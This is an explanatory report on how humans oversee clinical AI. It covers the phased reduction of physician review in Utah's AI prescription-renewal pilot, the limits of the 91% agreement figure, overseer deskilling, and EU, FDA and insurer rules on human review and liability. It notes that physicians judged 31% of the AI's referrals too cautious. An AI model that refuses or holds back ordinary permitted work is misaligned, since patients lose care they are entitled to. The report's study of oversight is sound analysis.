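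Live supervision occupies one physician for the whole chat, in addition to the one who sees the patient later. That is a reasonable precaution in a first study but would be an expensive way to run a service. Alan Health, a telehealth platform with a chatbot called Mo, uses a somewhat cheaper version. According to Vedadi and colleagues, a general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over the conversation. At the end, the practitioner reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. Patients can use this service only when enough doctors are free, and delayed approval is meant to remove that limit.

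The Boston study therefore gives some evidence that AMIE can interview patients safely under supervision. It doesn't show whether a doctor who read AMIE's notes hours later would catch its errors.

### How Utah plans to withdraw review in stages

Doctronic, a telehealth company, has run an AI service for prescription renewals in Utah since January 2026. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their medicine. The AI compares this with prescription records held by the Surescripts network, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It cannot start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

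The service covers about 190 drugs, including many blood-pressure tablets, the blood thinner apixaban and the Alzheimer's drug donepezil, so older people are obvious users. The father could not have used it to get his new tablet, but he could use it to renew the prescription when it runs out.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which, despite its title, all the parties have signed. It sets out three phases:

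| Phase | Patients | Renewals that physicians review | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | All | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | All | After the AI has issued it |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% each month | After the AI has issued it |

In every phase, the AI also refers doubtful cases to a physician, which is review by exception. In the early data, it referred 28% of requests. At that rate, for every 1,000 requests, physicians in phases one and two would review all 720 recommended renewals and the 280 referred cases. In phase three, they would review the 280 referred cases and a sample of 36 to 72 renewals, which would cut the number of reviews by about two-thirds, to between 316 and 352.

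Phase two doesn't reduce the number of reviews. It is faster because patients don't wait for a doctor, but they may already have taken a drug by the time the doctor decides they shouldn't have had it.

Pharmacists provide another check. Each renewal is labeled as coming from an AI, and pharmacists can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Doctronic does not alert the patient's own doctor to a renewal, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), although connected clinics can see the record in Surescripts. The clinician who knows the patient best may therefore be unaware of the renewal and take no part in checking it.

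### What 91% agreement can and cannot show

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's referrals and thought the other 31% were too cautious.

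If the first 250 patients had made one request each, these percentages would translate into roughly the following numbers:

| AI's decision | Cases | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 180 | First physician agreed in 164. A second physician supported the AI in 11 more, and 5 remained in doubt. |
| Referred to a physician | 70 | Referral was appropriate in 48 and too cautious in 22. |

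Agreement of 91% is not a detection rate. To calculate a detection rate, one has to know which recommendations were wrong, and the data show only which ones physicians questioned. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 recommended renewals are unsafe. Two very different reviewers could produce the same agreement:

| Reviewer | Unsafe renewals stopped | Safe renewals questioned | Agreement with the AI | Detection rate |
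|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 30 of 40 | 60 of 960 | 91% | 75% |
| Inattentive | 4 of 40 | 86 of 960 | 91% | 10% |

The 97% figure needs even more caution. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had doubted the AI, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. This procedure would not have caught a renewal that the first physician wrongly approved. The second physician sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the reviewed cases, which suggests that many of the first physicians' doubts were false overrides, although the second physician could also have been wrong.

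According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The rate of agreement between reviewers is a better benchmark than 100%, because good doctors differ over how much information a renewal needs. But two doctors who read the same AI-written history can overlook the same missing fact. Most requests for a long-used medicine are probably safe, which also raises agreement. If two physicians each approved 91% of cases at random, they would still agree about 84% of the time.

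The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company gains if review becomes lighter. That is a good reason for an outside check, though it doesn't make their judgments wrong. The state has asked a third party to validate the company's data and has started an independent evaluation. Validation can confirm that the physicians agreed in 91% of cases. But outside clinicians would have to re-examine a sample of the approved renewals to learn whether the physicians were right, preferably with fuller medical records than the first reviewers had.

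The state has released some information about safety. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm typical users.

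These signs are encouraging, but the sample is small. If none of the first 250 patients comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. If there is still no serious harm after phase two, with 1,250 patients, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%. Both figures assume that the company or the state hears about every case of serious harm.

### What the reviewers could not see

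A doctor who reviews a prescription renewal depends on what the AI has collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares the Surescripts record with the full record at a patient's regular clinic. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a patient has filled, while the clinic's record may also show failing kidneys, falling blood pressure or a hospital letter that stopped the medicine last week. If the patient doesn't mention these things, both the AI and the doctor may approve a renewal that looks reasonable.

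The office replies that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. Strictly requiring full records would also exclude people who have no regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But the office concedes in its memo that a full record matters most for long-term illness, which the pilot is designed for.

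The memo recommends a compromise in which Doctronic would encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and would note the reason if they declined. One argument for this leniency is that the service already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But that exclusion is evidently incomplete, because the memo also proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, and regular kidney checks for people on certain blood thinners.

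The memo's proposals for individual drugs are stricter. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, stroke symptoms, recent or planned procedures, and new painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. A patient on one of these drugs would also have to see a physician after about 90 days.

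These proposals followed public criticism by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. The critics could look at the whole list of drugs and ask which ones were dangerous to renew in this way, whereas a physician who approves one request at a time may never step back to ask that. Removing a risky drug also works without anyone's vigilance. (The state's slides mention one removed drug, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports two.)

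### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned of only after the launch. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to consider side effects, new interactions, the dose and whether the medicine still works. Patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on a poor treatment for months or years.

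The state refused the next day. Officials wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that a physician was reviewing every renewal. They concluded that the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". They added that only 11 of the 14 board members had signed the letter and that the board should have acted in a public meeting. The members present at a public meeting on 21 May ratified the letter unanimously, according to the minutes of the Utah Medical Board (2026).

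The state's main reply is reasonable for phase one but does not answer the objection to the later phases. If the pilot is safe because of physician review, the state needs separate evidence that the AI is safe alone before it removes that review. The reply also depends on the review working. In the experiments with planted errors, doctors missed many of them. Those experiments did not involve prescription renewals, which may be easier to check, but Utah's data don't show that they are.

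The board's position also has a gap, because it compares the AI with a careful reassessment by a doctor, which many patients don't get when they renew a prescription. The fairest comparison would be with ordinary renewals in Utah, including those that arrive late or never. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and waits three weeks for an appointment is also at risk. In its three-month update, the state admitted that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, so neither side could settle this point with data.

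Relations have since improved. The state and the board have set up a joint working group, and the board has chosen a physician to oversee the reviews for a newer pilot.

### When the state may reduce the checks

Physicians were still approving every Doctronic renewal in October 2026, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The only published results therefore come from the phase in which physicians approve every renewal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The contract's first 12 months, counted from the last signature, ended in late October. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 more months if the state agrees.

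Doctronic's contract lists what the company must measure before the checks change, such as agreement between the AI and physicians, but it sets no minimum score. In a newer Utah pilot, Nolla Health's app prescribes creams and gels for acne. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two conditions for moving to the next phase of that pilot. The AI must agree with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a reason why a patient should not get the drug. Physicians review prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and those for the next 400 weekly, then check at least 10% each month.

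Doctronic would fail the 95% test based on the first physician's verdict (91%) but pass it based on the more generous count (97%), so the choice of measure could determine when oversight is reduced.

A threshold for agreement also creates an incentive to approve too readily, because each approval raises the score and brings the next phase closer. Human checks could therefore be removed soonest where they are least careful. The rule about hard stops is better because it targets a particular kind of serious error, but someone still has to notice each one that the AI misses.

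Utah could fix this by planting test errors during phase one, while physicians still approve every renewal in advance. If the reviewers caught 90% of the planted errors and found almost none in real renewals, Utah would have a strong case for reducing the review. If they caught only 30%, their high agreement with the AI would be weak evidence that it was accurate.

Once the checks become lighter, the AI's own referrals will matter more. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians found many referrals too cautious. That would save time for patients and doctors, but it would also remove review from the cases the AI is least sure about. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to a data sheet quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with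 AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

Referral can also support health workers with little training. Vedadi and colleagues describe ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India who look after mothers and children after only a few weeks of training. The chatbot passes questions it cannot answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on an answer, and the service then adds to its knowledge base. This uses scarce expertise well, as long as the chatbot correctly identifies the questions it cannot answer.

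### Oversight after launch

Utah's plan specifies who will check the AI in later years and how often, but many services may have no such plan. A review reported in November 2026 found no description of a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight in any of 12 clinical AI deployments. The sample was small, and some deployments may have had a mechanism that wasn't described. But a hospital with nothing in writing will find it hard to show that anyone is still checking the AI.

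Continuing oversight matters because the tool can change. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar whose commentary TechTarget summarizes, warns of "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to an accepted product without the scrutiny it first received. Doctronic hopes to add new medicines, possibly including injectable ones. Good results with blood-pressure tablets would be weak evidence that the AI can safely renew an injection for diabetes. A sensible rule would start each new group of drugs at phase one.

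### When the overseer loses practice

Doctors who oversee an AI can also lose skill, because leaving part of the work to it gives them less practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopies in which AI software marks suspicious growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. Their measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. (This is different from an overseer's detection rate.)

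| Period | AI used in the examination | Examinations that found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | No | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| After AI | No | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| After AI | Yes | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

When doctors worked without AI, the share of examinations in which they found adenomas was 6 percentage points lower than before (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to depend on the software and looked less carefully when it was off.

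The main criticism is that the doctors may have been more rushed in the second period, when the centres did 1,382 of these examinations, up 74% from 795 in the first. The last row of the table supports this criticism by showing that the doctors' rate with AI was 3 points lower than their rate before it arrived. If lost skill were the whole explanation, they should have done at least as well with AI as before. The difference could also be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study had no comparison centres that never used AI.

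The date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so nearly half of the examinations in the second period took place without it. That much unaided practice makes a loss of skill within three months less believable. If the loss was real, it is more worrying, because the occasional AI-free session that a hospital might schedule would not be enough to prevent it.

A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, keep their workloads equal, and then test all of them without it. Until someone does this, loss of skill is a plausible risk supported by one suggestive study. Hospitals can still measure how well their doctors work unaided before introducing a tool, since they can't get that baseline afterwards.

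The other arrangements could have a similar effect. A doctor who approves g-AMIE's notes all day interviews fewer patients herself, and a physician in Utah's third phase would review only a small share of routine renewals. Both might gradually get worse at noticing when the AI has failed to ask an important question.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | What it can catch | Clinician time | Evidence |
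|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring (AMIE in Boston) | Dangerous or distressing turns in a conversation, as they happen | A physician for the whole chat, plus the usual appointment | 100 patients, no chats stopped, no comparison group |
| Delayed approval (g-AMIE) | Wrong advice before the patient sees it, if the note or transcript reveals the problem | About 60% of a text consultation | A simulated trial with 60 cases, in which doctors' edits did not improve diagnoses overall |
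| Approval of every renewal (Doctronic, phase one) | Unsuitable renewals before the pharmacy gets them, if the AI has collected the relevant facts | 1,000 reviews per 1,000 requests | Five months of company data showing agreement but no detection rate |
| Review soon after issue (Doctronic, phase two) | The same errors, possibly after the patient has taken the drug | 1,000 reviews per 1,000 requests, without delaying the patient | No published results |
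| Random sampling with referrals (Doctronic, phase three) | Frequent faults, and cases the AI itself finds doubtful | About 316 to 352 reviews per 1,000 requests | No published results for sampling; physicians agreed with 69% of referrals in phase one |
| Removing risky drugs from the service | Every AI renewal of those drugs | A one-time expert review, repeated when the service changes | No outcome data, but it does not depend on a reviewer's vigilance |

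## What laws and professional rules ask of the overseer

Most rules on AI in care require a qualified human who can overrule the tool, but few require anyone to find out how many of the tool's errors that human catches.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves its oversight duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, place most clinical AI in that class, including tools that read scans, support clinical decisions or sort patients by urgency. They put chatbots that give general health information in a lower class, where the main duty is to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The father who asked about his tablet was therefore probably using a system that needs no human overseer by law. (A chatbot that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment may count as a medical device, which would change the answer.)

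Article 14 of the Act puts duties on the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
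- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 covers deployers, such as hospitals. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support those people. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to pose a risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the appointment of competent people as a deployer's only explicit oversight duty.

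These articles cover most of what an overseer needs, but they don't mention time to review the AI's output. "Support" could include it, but no explicit limit stops a hospital from giving a trained doctor twenty AI drafts to approve between two patients. The logs could help if they record what doctors did with each output. But as with Utah's 91%, a count of agreements and overrides doesn't show which of them were right.

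Article 14 goes further than older European law. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a human's presence may be enough to avoid it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, though it is hard to say how effective it must be when nobody has defined "safe enough".

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Medical AI has no such rule, and copying it would not clearly help. Two reviewers who each catch a third of a tool's errors would together catch 56%, if their misses were unrelated. But if each also rejects 3% of the correct outputs, and either can block an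 output, together they would reject 5.9% of the correct outputs. The check would then reduce errors only if the tool were wrong more than 9.6% of the time, compared with 8.3% for one reviewer.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. The amendment also softened a separate duty on training, so employers now have to support their staff's knowledge of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

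Hospitals may need the extra time. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. Breaches of its high-risk rules carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The rules could also change again. Legislators rejected a plan to take medical devices largely out of the Act, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, but Taylor Wessing expects a pending revision of EU device law to decide how the two sets of rules fit together (*AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026).

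### A duty to be aware of automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it gives the duty to the right party, because the provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the hospital controls several of its causes, such as workload and the working environment.

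They also see a considerable risk that providers will consider the duty met once they have given notice, for example by adding a sentence to the manual telling doctors that people tend to rely too much on AI. In their view, Article 14 requires measures that actually make the bias less likely.

The experiments support them on this point. In the first Qazi trial, flawed advice still misled the doctors after 20 hours of training, so a sentence in a manual is unlikely to protect them better than the training did.

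A regulator would struggle to prove that a provider had failed, because one accepted error doesn't show a bias, and some decisions, such as the doses in the intensive care simulation, have no agreed right answer.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider may protect itself by making overseers too suspicious, for example by adding expressions of doubt to every output. The hospital and its patients would then bear the consequences of false overrides. Article 14 does not name underreliance, the opposite of automation bias, although it was the main problem among the dermatologists.

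### The FDA's condition of independent review

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check software can free the software from regulation. Congress decided in 2016 that some decision support software is not a medical device, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows how the agency reads the law. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the later version, lists four conditions, and software must meet all of them:

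1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decision with recommendations.
4. Its purpose includes letting that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

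To meet the last condition, the developer has to describe the software's inputs, methods, data sources, validation and limitations in plain language, according to the National Law Review. It must also show the patient information a clinician needs to review the recommendation.

This condition concerns the software's purpose and what it displays, so software can qualify even if a doctor never opens the explanation. Reading the explanation may not help much, since the doctors tested by Chanda and colleagues often gave up a right answer when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The exemption therefore relies on a human check, with no evidence that the check works, for software the FDA has not examined.

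The FDA recognises that review takes time. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that software for time-critical decisions may fail the fourth condition, because a clinician may not have time to review its reasoning. The FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", but one of its examples is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, which remains a regulated device. A doctor with two minutes per patient is also short of time, but the decision may not count as time-critical.

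In another example, software proposes a treatment plan, including medicines, for a person with cognitive impairment, and a professional revises and finalises it. The software bases the plan on the patient's diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and preferences. If only one plan is clinically appropriate and the software offers only that one, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules. If the same software also analyses brain scans, the rules apply. The difference depends on the type of data, although a wrong dose would be equally hard to notice in both versions.

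The exemption covers only software for professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, but Covington notes that the new guidance contains nothing specific about tools for consumers. The guidance therefore sets no standard for what the father or his daughter should be able to check.

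### When an insurer's algorithm suggests a denial

Health insurers also use AI to help decide whether a treatment is necessary and how long to pay for it. Here the overseer works for the insurer, which saves money when it denies coverage. In *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) list concerns about automation bias and about what the "humans in the loop" contribute, and conclude that insurers and hospitals have not yet fully ensured responsible use.

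Many older Americans get their Medicare benefits through private Medicare Advantage plans. Since 2024, federal rules have required a physician or other professional with suitable expertise to review any denial based on medical necessity before the plan issues it. The plan must also consider the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendations. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency told plans that they may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital, but that they cannot end payment based on that prediction alone.

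California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, similarly bars AI tools from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. Insurers must also periodically review the tool's performance and outcomes. But federal law largely overrides state rules on Medicare Advantage, so the statute does less for older Californians than its wording suggests.

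Both sets of rules concentrate on denials and let insurers automate approvals. This is a sensible use of reviewers' limited time, since a wrongful denial can send a frail person home too early, while a wrongful approval mostly costs money. But neither requires a minimum review time per case or makes insurers measure how many wrongful denials their reviewers stop.

In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. They allege that the company used the tool's predictions to override treating doctors and pressed employees to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need,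 and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

If the allegation about the 1% target is true, the employees had the job of overseeing the tool without the authority to do it. When the tool predicted a 20-day stay, the target would have allowed the actual stay to differ by no more than about five hours.

The plaintiffs also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients won more than nine in ten of their appeals. That figure is the success rate of appeals, not the tool's error rate, and according to the complaint only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would be 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, which is little evidence about the other 9,980 denials. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but many who were too ill or tired to appeal may have had strong cases too.

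In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. UnitedHealth had told members in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true, and the case moved to discovery, in which the parties exchange evidence.

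### Who takes the blame

American medical boards expect the doctor to answer for an error that an overseer misses. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license doctors, said in April 2024 that the physician is "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. According to Ashoo, the federation accepted that a physician may be unable to explain exactly how an AI reached its recommendation, but still required the physician to be able to justify the decision. Ashoo was still citing that policy in October 2026, as an expectation that research on missed errors has since called into question.

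Critics of such rules often use a term from Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system they could barely control, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. The doctor with twenty AI drafts is in this position because her name is on the letter that left out an allergy, even though the developer built the model and the hospital set her workload.

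Gaube and colleagues also warn of oversight that gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians accepted that responsibility stays with them, but pointed out that they do not control how AI systems work. One thought developers should share the responsibility but doubted that they would. Patients in the same study wanted one identifiable person to answer for each decision, and one said, "There has to be a physician behind it."

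Defenders of personal responsibility can reply that it keeps clinicians attentive, because a doctor who will have to explain a mistake has a reason to read the draft properly. Laux and Ruschemeier lend this argument some support by including accountability for outcomes among the factors that psychologists link to automation bias.

Holding doctors liable for missed AI errors works only to the extent that trying harder helps them catch those errors. Higher clinical stakes did not help the junior clinicians who looked for an LLM's false statements, which suggests that motivation was not their main problem. This is weak evidence, because the stakes were simulated and nobody risked a lawsuit. Fear of blame can also lead a doctor to reject correct advice or order needless tests. Dividing responsibility according to control would be fairer and probably safer. The doctor would answer for ignoring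 a plain warning, the hospital for a workload that made checking impossible, and the developer for faults that no reader of the output could have seen.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic raises a different worry, that too little accountability will remain. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) reports that the state promised not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as the company keeps to its contract. Mello still thinks the pilot deserves serious analysis, because many patients have trouble reaching a doctor and prescribers handle renewal requests by email without pay.

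As long as physicians approve every renewal, a harmed patient can identify the physician who approved it. In the third phase, most renewals will have no such person. If the AI renews a drug it should have stopped and the company has followed every term of the contract, the state has given up its usual means of discipline. That promise is not immunity from lawsuits, but a patient who sued would have to show what a careful AI should have done, and there is little precedent for that.

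### Whom the public blames

*From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises research showing that the public tends to hold the physician responsible when AI-assisted care goes wrong, while physicians more often hold developers and institutions responsible. It also cites a study in which mock jurors did not judge clinicians more harshly for following AI advice that matched standard care.

How jurors see a doctor's liability can also depend on what the doctor visibly did. *When AI Flags a Brain Bleed and the Radiologist Disagrees, Jurors Notice* reports on a mock-jury study from March 2026 in which an AI flags a brain scan as abnormal, the radiologist sees nothing wrong, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. The number of times the radiologist had looked at the scan strongly affected jurors' views of liability.

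People can also blame the hospital. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, ran two experiments in which people read about a patient who was harmed. In the first experiment, 299 participants read that an AI, a physician, or both had been involved, then rated the hospital's responsibility and how likely they were to complain or take legal action.

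| Average rating, first experiment | AI alone | Physician and AI | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's responsibility | 5.80 | 5.10 | 4.67 |
| Likelihood of a complaint | 5.88 | 5.11 | 4.57 |
| Likelihood of legal action | 5.46 | 4.82 | 4.23 |

Adding a physician lowered all three ratings, but they stayed higher than those for a physician alone. The second experiment, with 602 participants, compared three kinds of collaboration, labeled autonomous, sequential and interactive. The university's Institute of Metabolic Science describes the kind that helped as active and meaningful collaboration rather than simply relying on the AI.

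| Average rating, second experiment | AI alone | Autonomous | Sequential | Interactive | Physician alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's responsibility | 5.59 | 5.68 | 5.38 | 4.87 | 4.82 |
| Likelihood of a complaint | 5.43 | 5.49 | 5.20 | 4.65 | 4.43 |
| Likelihood of legal action | 4.62 | 4.64 | 4.34 | 4.09 | 3.72 |

Only interactive collaboration significantly reduced the hospital's responsibility and the likelihood of a complaint compared with AI alone. The drop in legal action could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Interactive collaboration does seem to reduce responsibility more than sequential collaboration, since the half-point gap is more than twice its standard error (calculated from the paper's confidence intervals).

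These results give hospitals a reason to involve doctors properly, but hospitals can benefit just from the appearance of involvement. The patient was harmed in every version, regardless of the physician's involvement. A hospital could earn the same leniency by documenting long discussions between doctor and AI that catch no additional errors.

Participants also rated only the hospital's blame. They blamed it least when a physician had acted alone, perhaps because they blamed the physician instead. If interactive collaboration reduces the hospital's blame in the same way, it shifts blame onto the doctor, much as Elish described. An experiment could test this by asking participants to divide the blame among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

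### Having an overseer and showing that oversight works

The rules differ in how much they ask of the human, but hardly any of them ask for results.

| Rule | What it asks of the human | Evidence that the check works |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from 2027–28) | Ability to understand, question, override and stop the system | Oversight must be effective, with no stated threshold |
| AI Act, Article 26 (from 2027–28) | Competence, training and authority | None specified, though the hospital must monitor the system and keep logs |
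| FDA exemption | Ability to review the basis of a recommendation | None in the legal conditions |
| Medicare Advantage rules | Suitable expertise, and review of each denial on medical grounds | None for the reviewer |
| California's SB 1120 | A licence and competence in the clinical issue | Periodic review of the tool, none for the reviewer |
| Medical boards' 2024 policy | Responsibility for harm | None |

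Article 14 comes closest, because it uses the word "effectively". Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways to specify what that word requires. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the overseer has had training, has heard about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could observe overseers at work for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they detect and override.

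The checklist requires few resources, but a hospital could satisfy every item even if its doctors miss two-thirds of the errors. Testing shows more directly whether oversight works. However, it needs specialists, may have to be repeated whenever the software or staff change, and may produce results that don't apply to other wards. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a test where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, a company can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

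A European standard may settle part of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft on human oversight, has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another, less than a page long, called "Testing for automation bias". According to DIN, the draft was open for public comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, so the wording may still change. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the matching parts of the Act, so even a short clause on testing would be important.

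A legal test of overseers should compare the error rate after review with the rate before it, and give more weight to the errors that do most harm. A minimum detection rate would be a bad test because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose a tool makes 20 errors per 1,000 outputs. One reviewer catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the correct outputs, which leaves 102 errors, counting wrongful rejections. Another catches only 40% but rejects just 0.5% of the correct outputs, which leaves 17. A legal minimum of 75% would approve the first reviewer, who increases the number of errors fivefold, and fail the second, who slightly reduces it.

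A small care home could not run such a test, but the provider could. It could have staff from several hospitals and homes work on invented patient cases, then publish the workload at which the check still reduced errors. Each buyer would then only need to show that its own staff have at least as much time and training as the people in the test. For AI in medical devices, the postponement leaves until August 2028 to decide whether to require this of providers.
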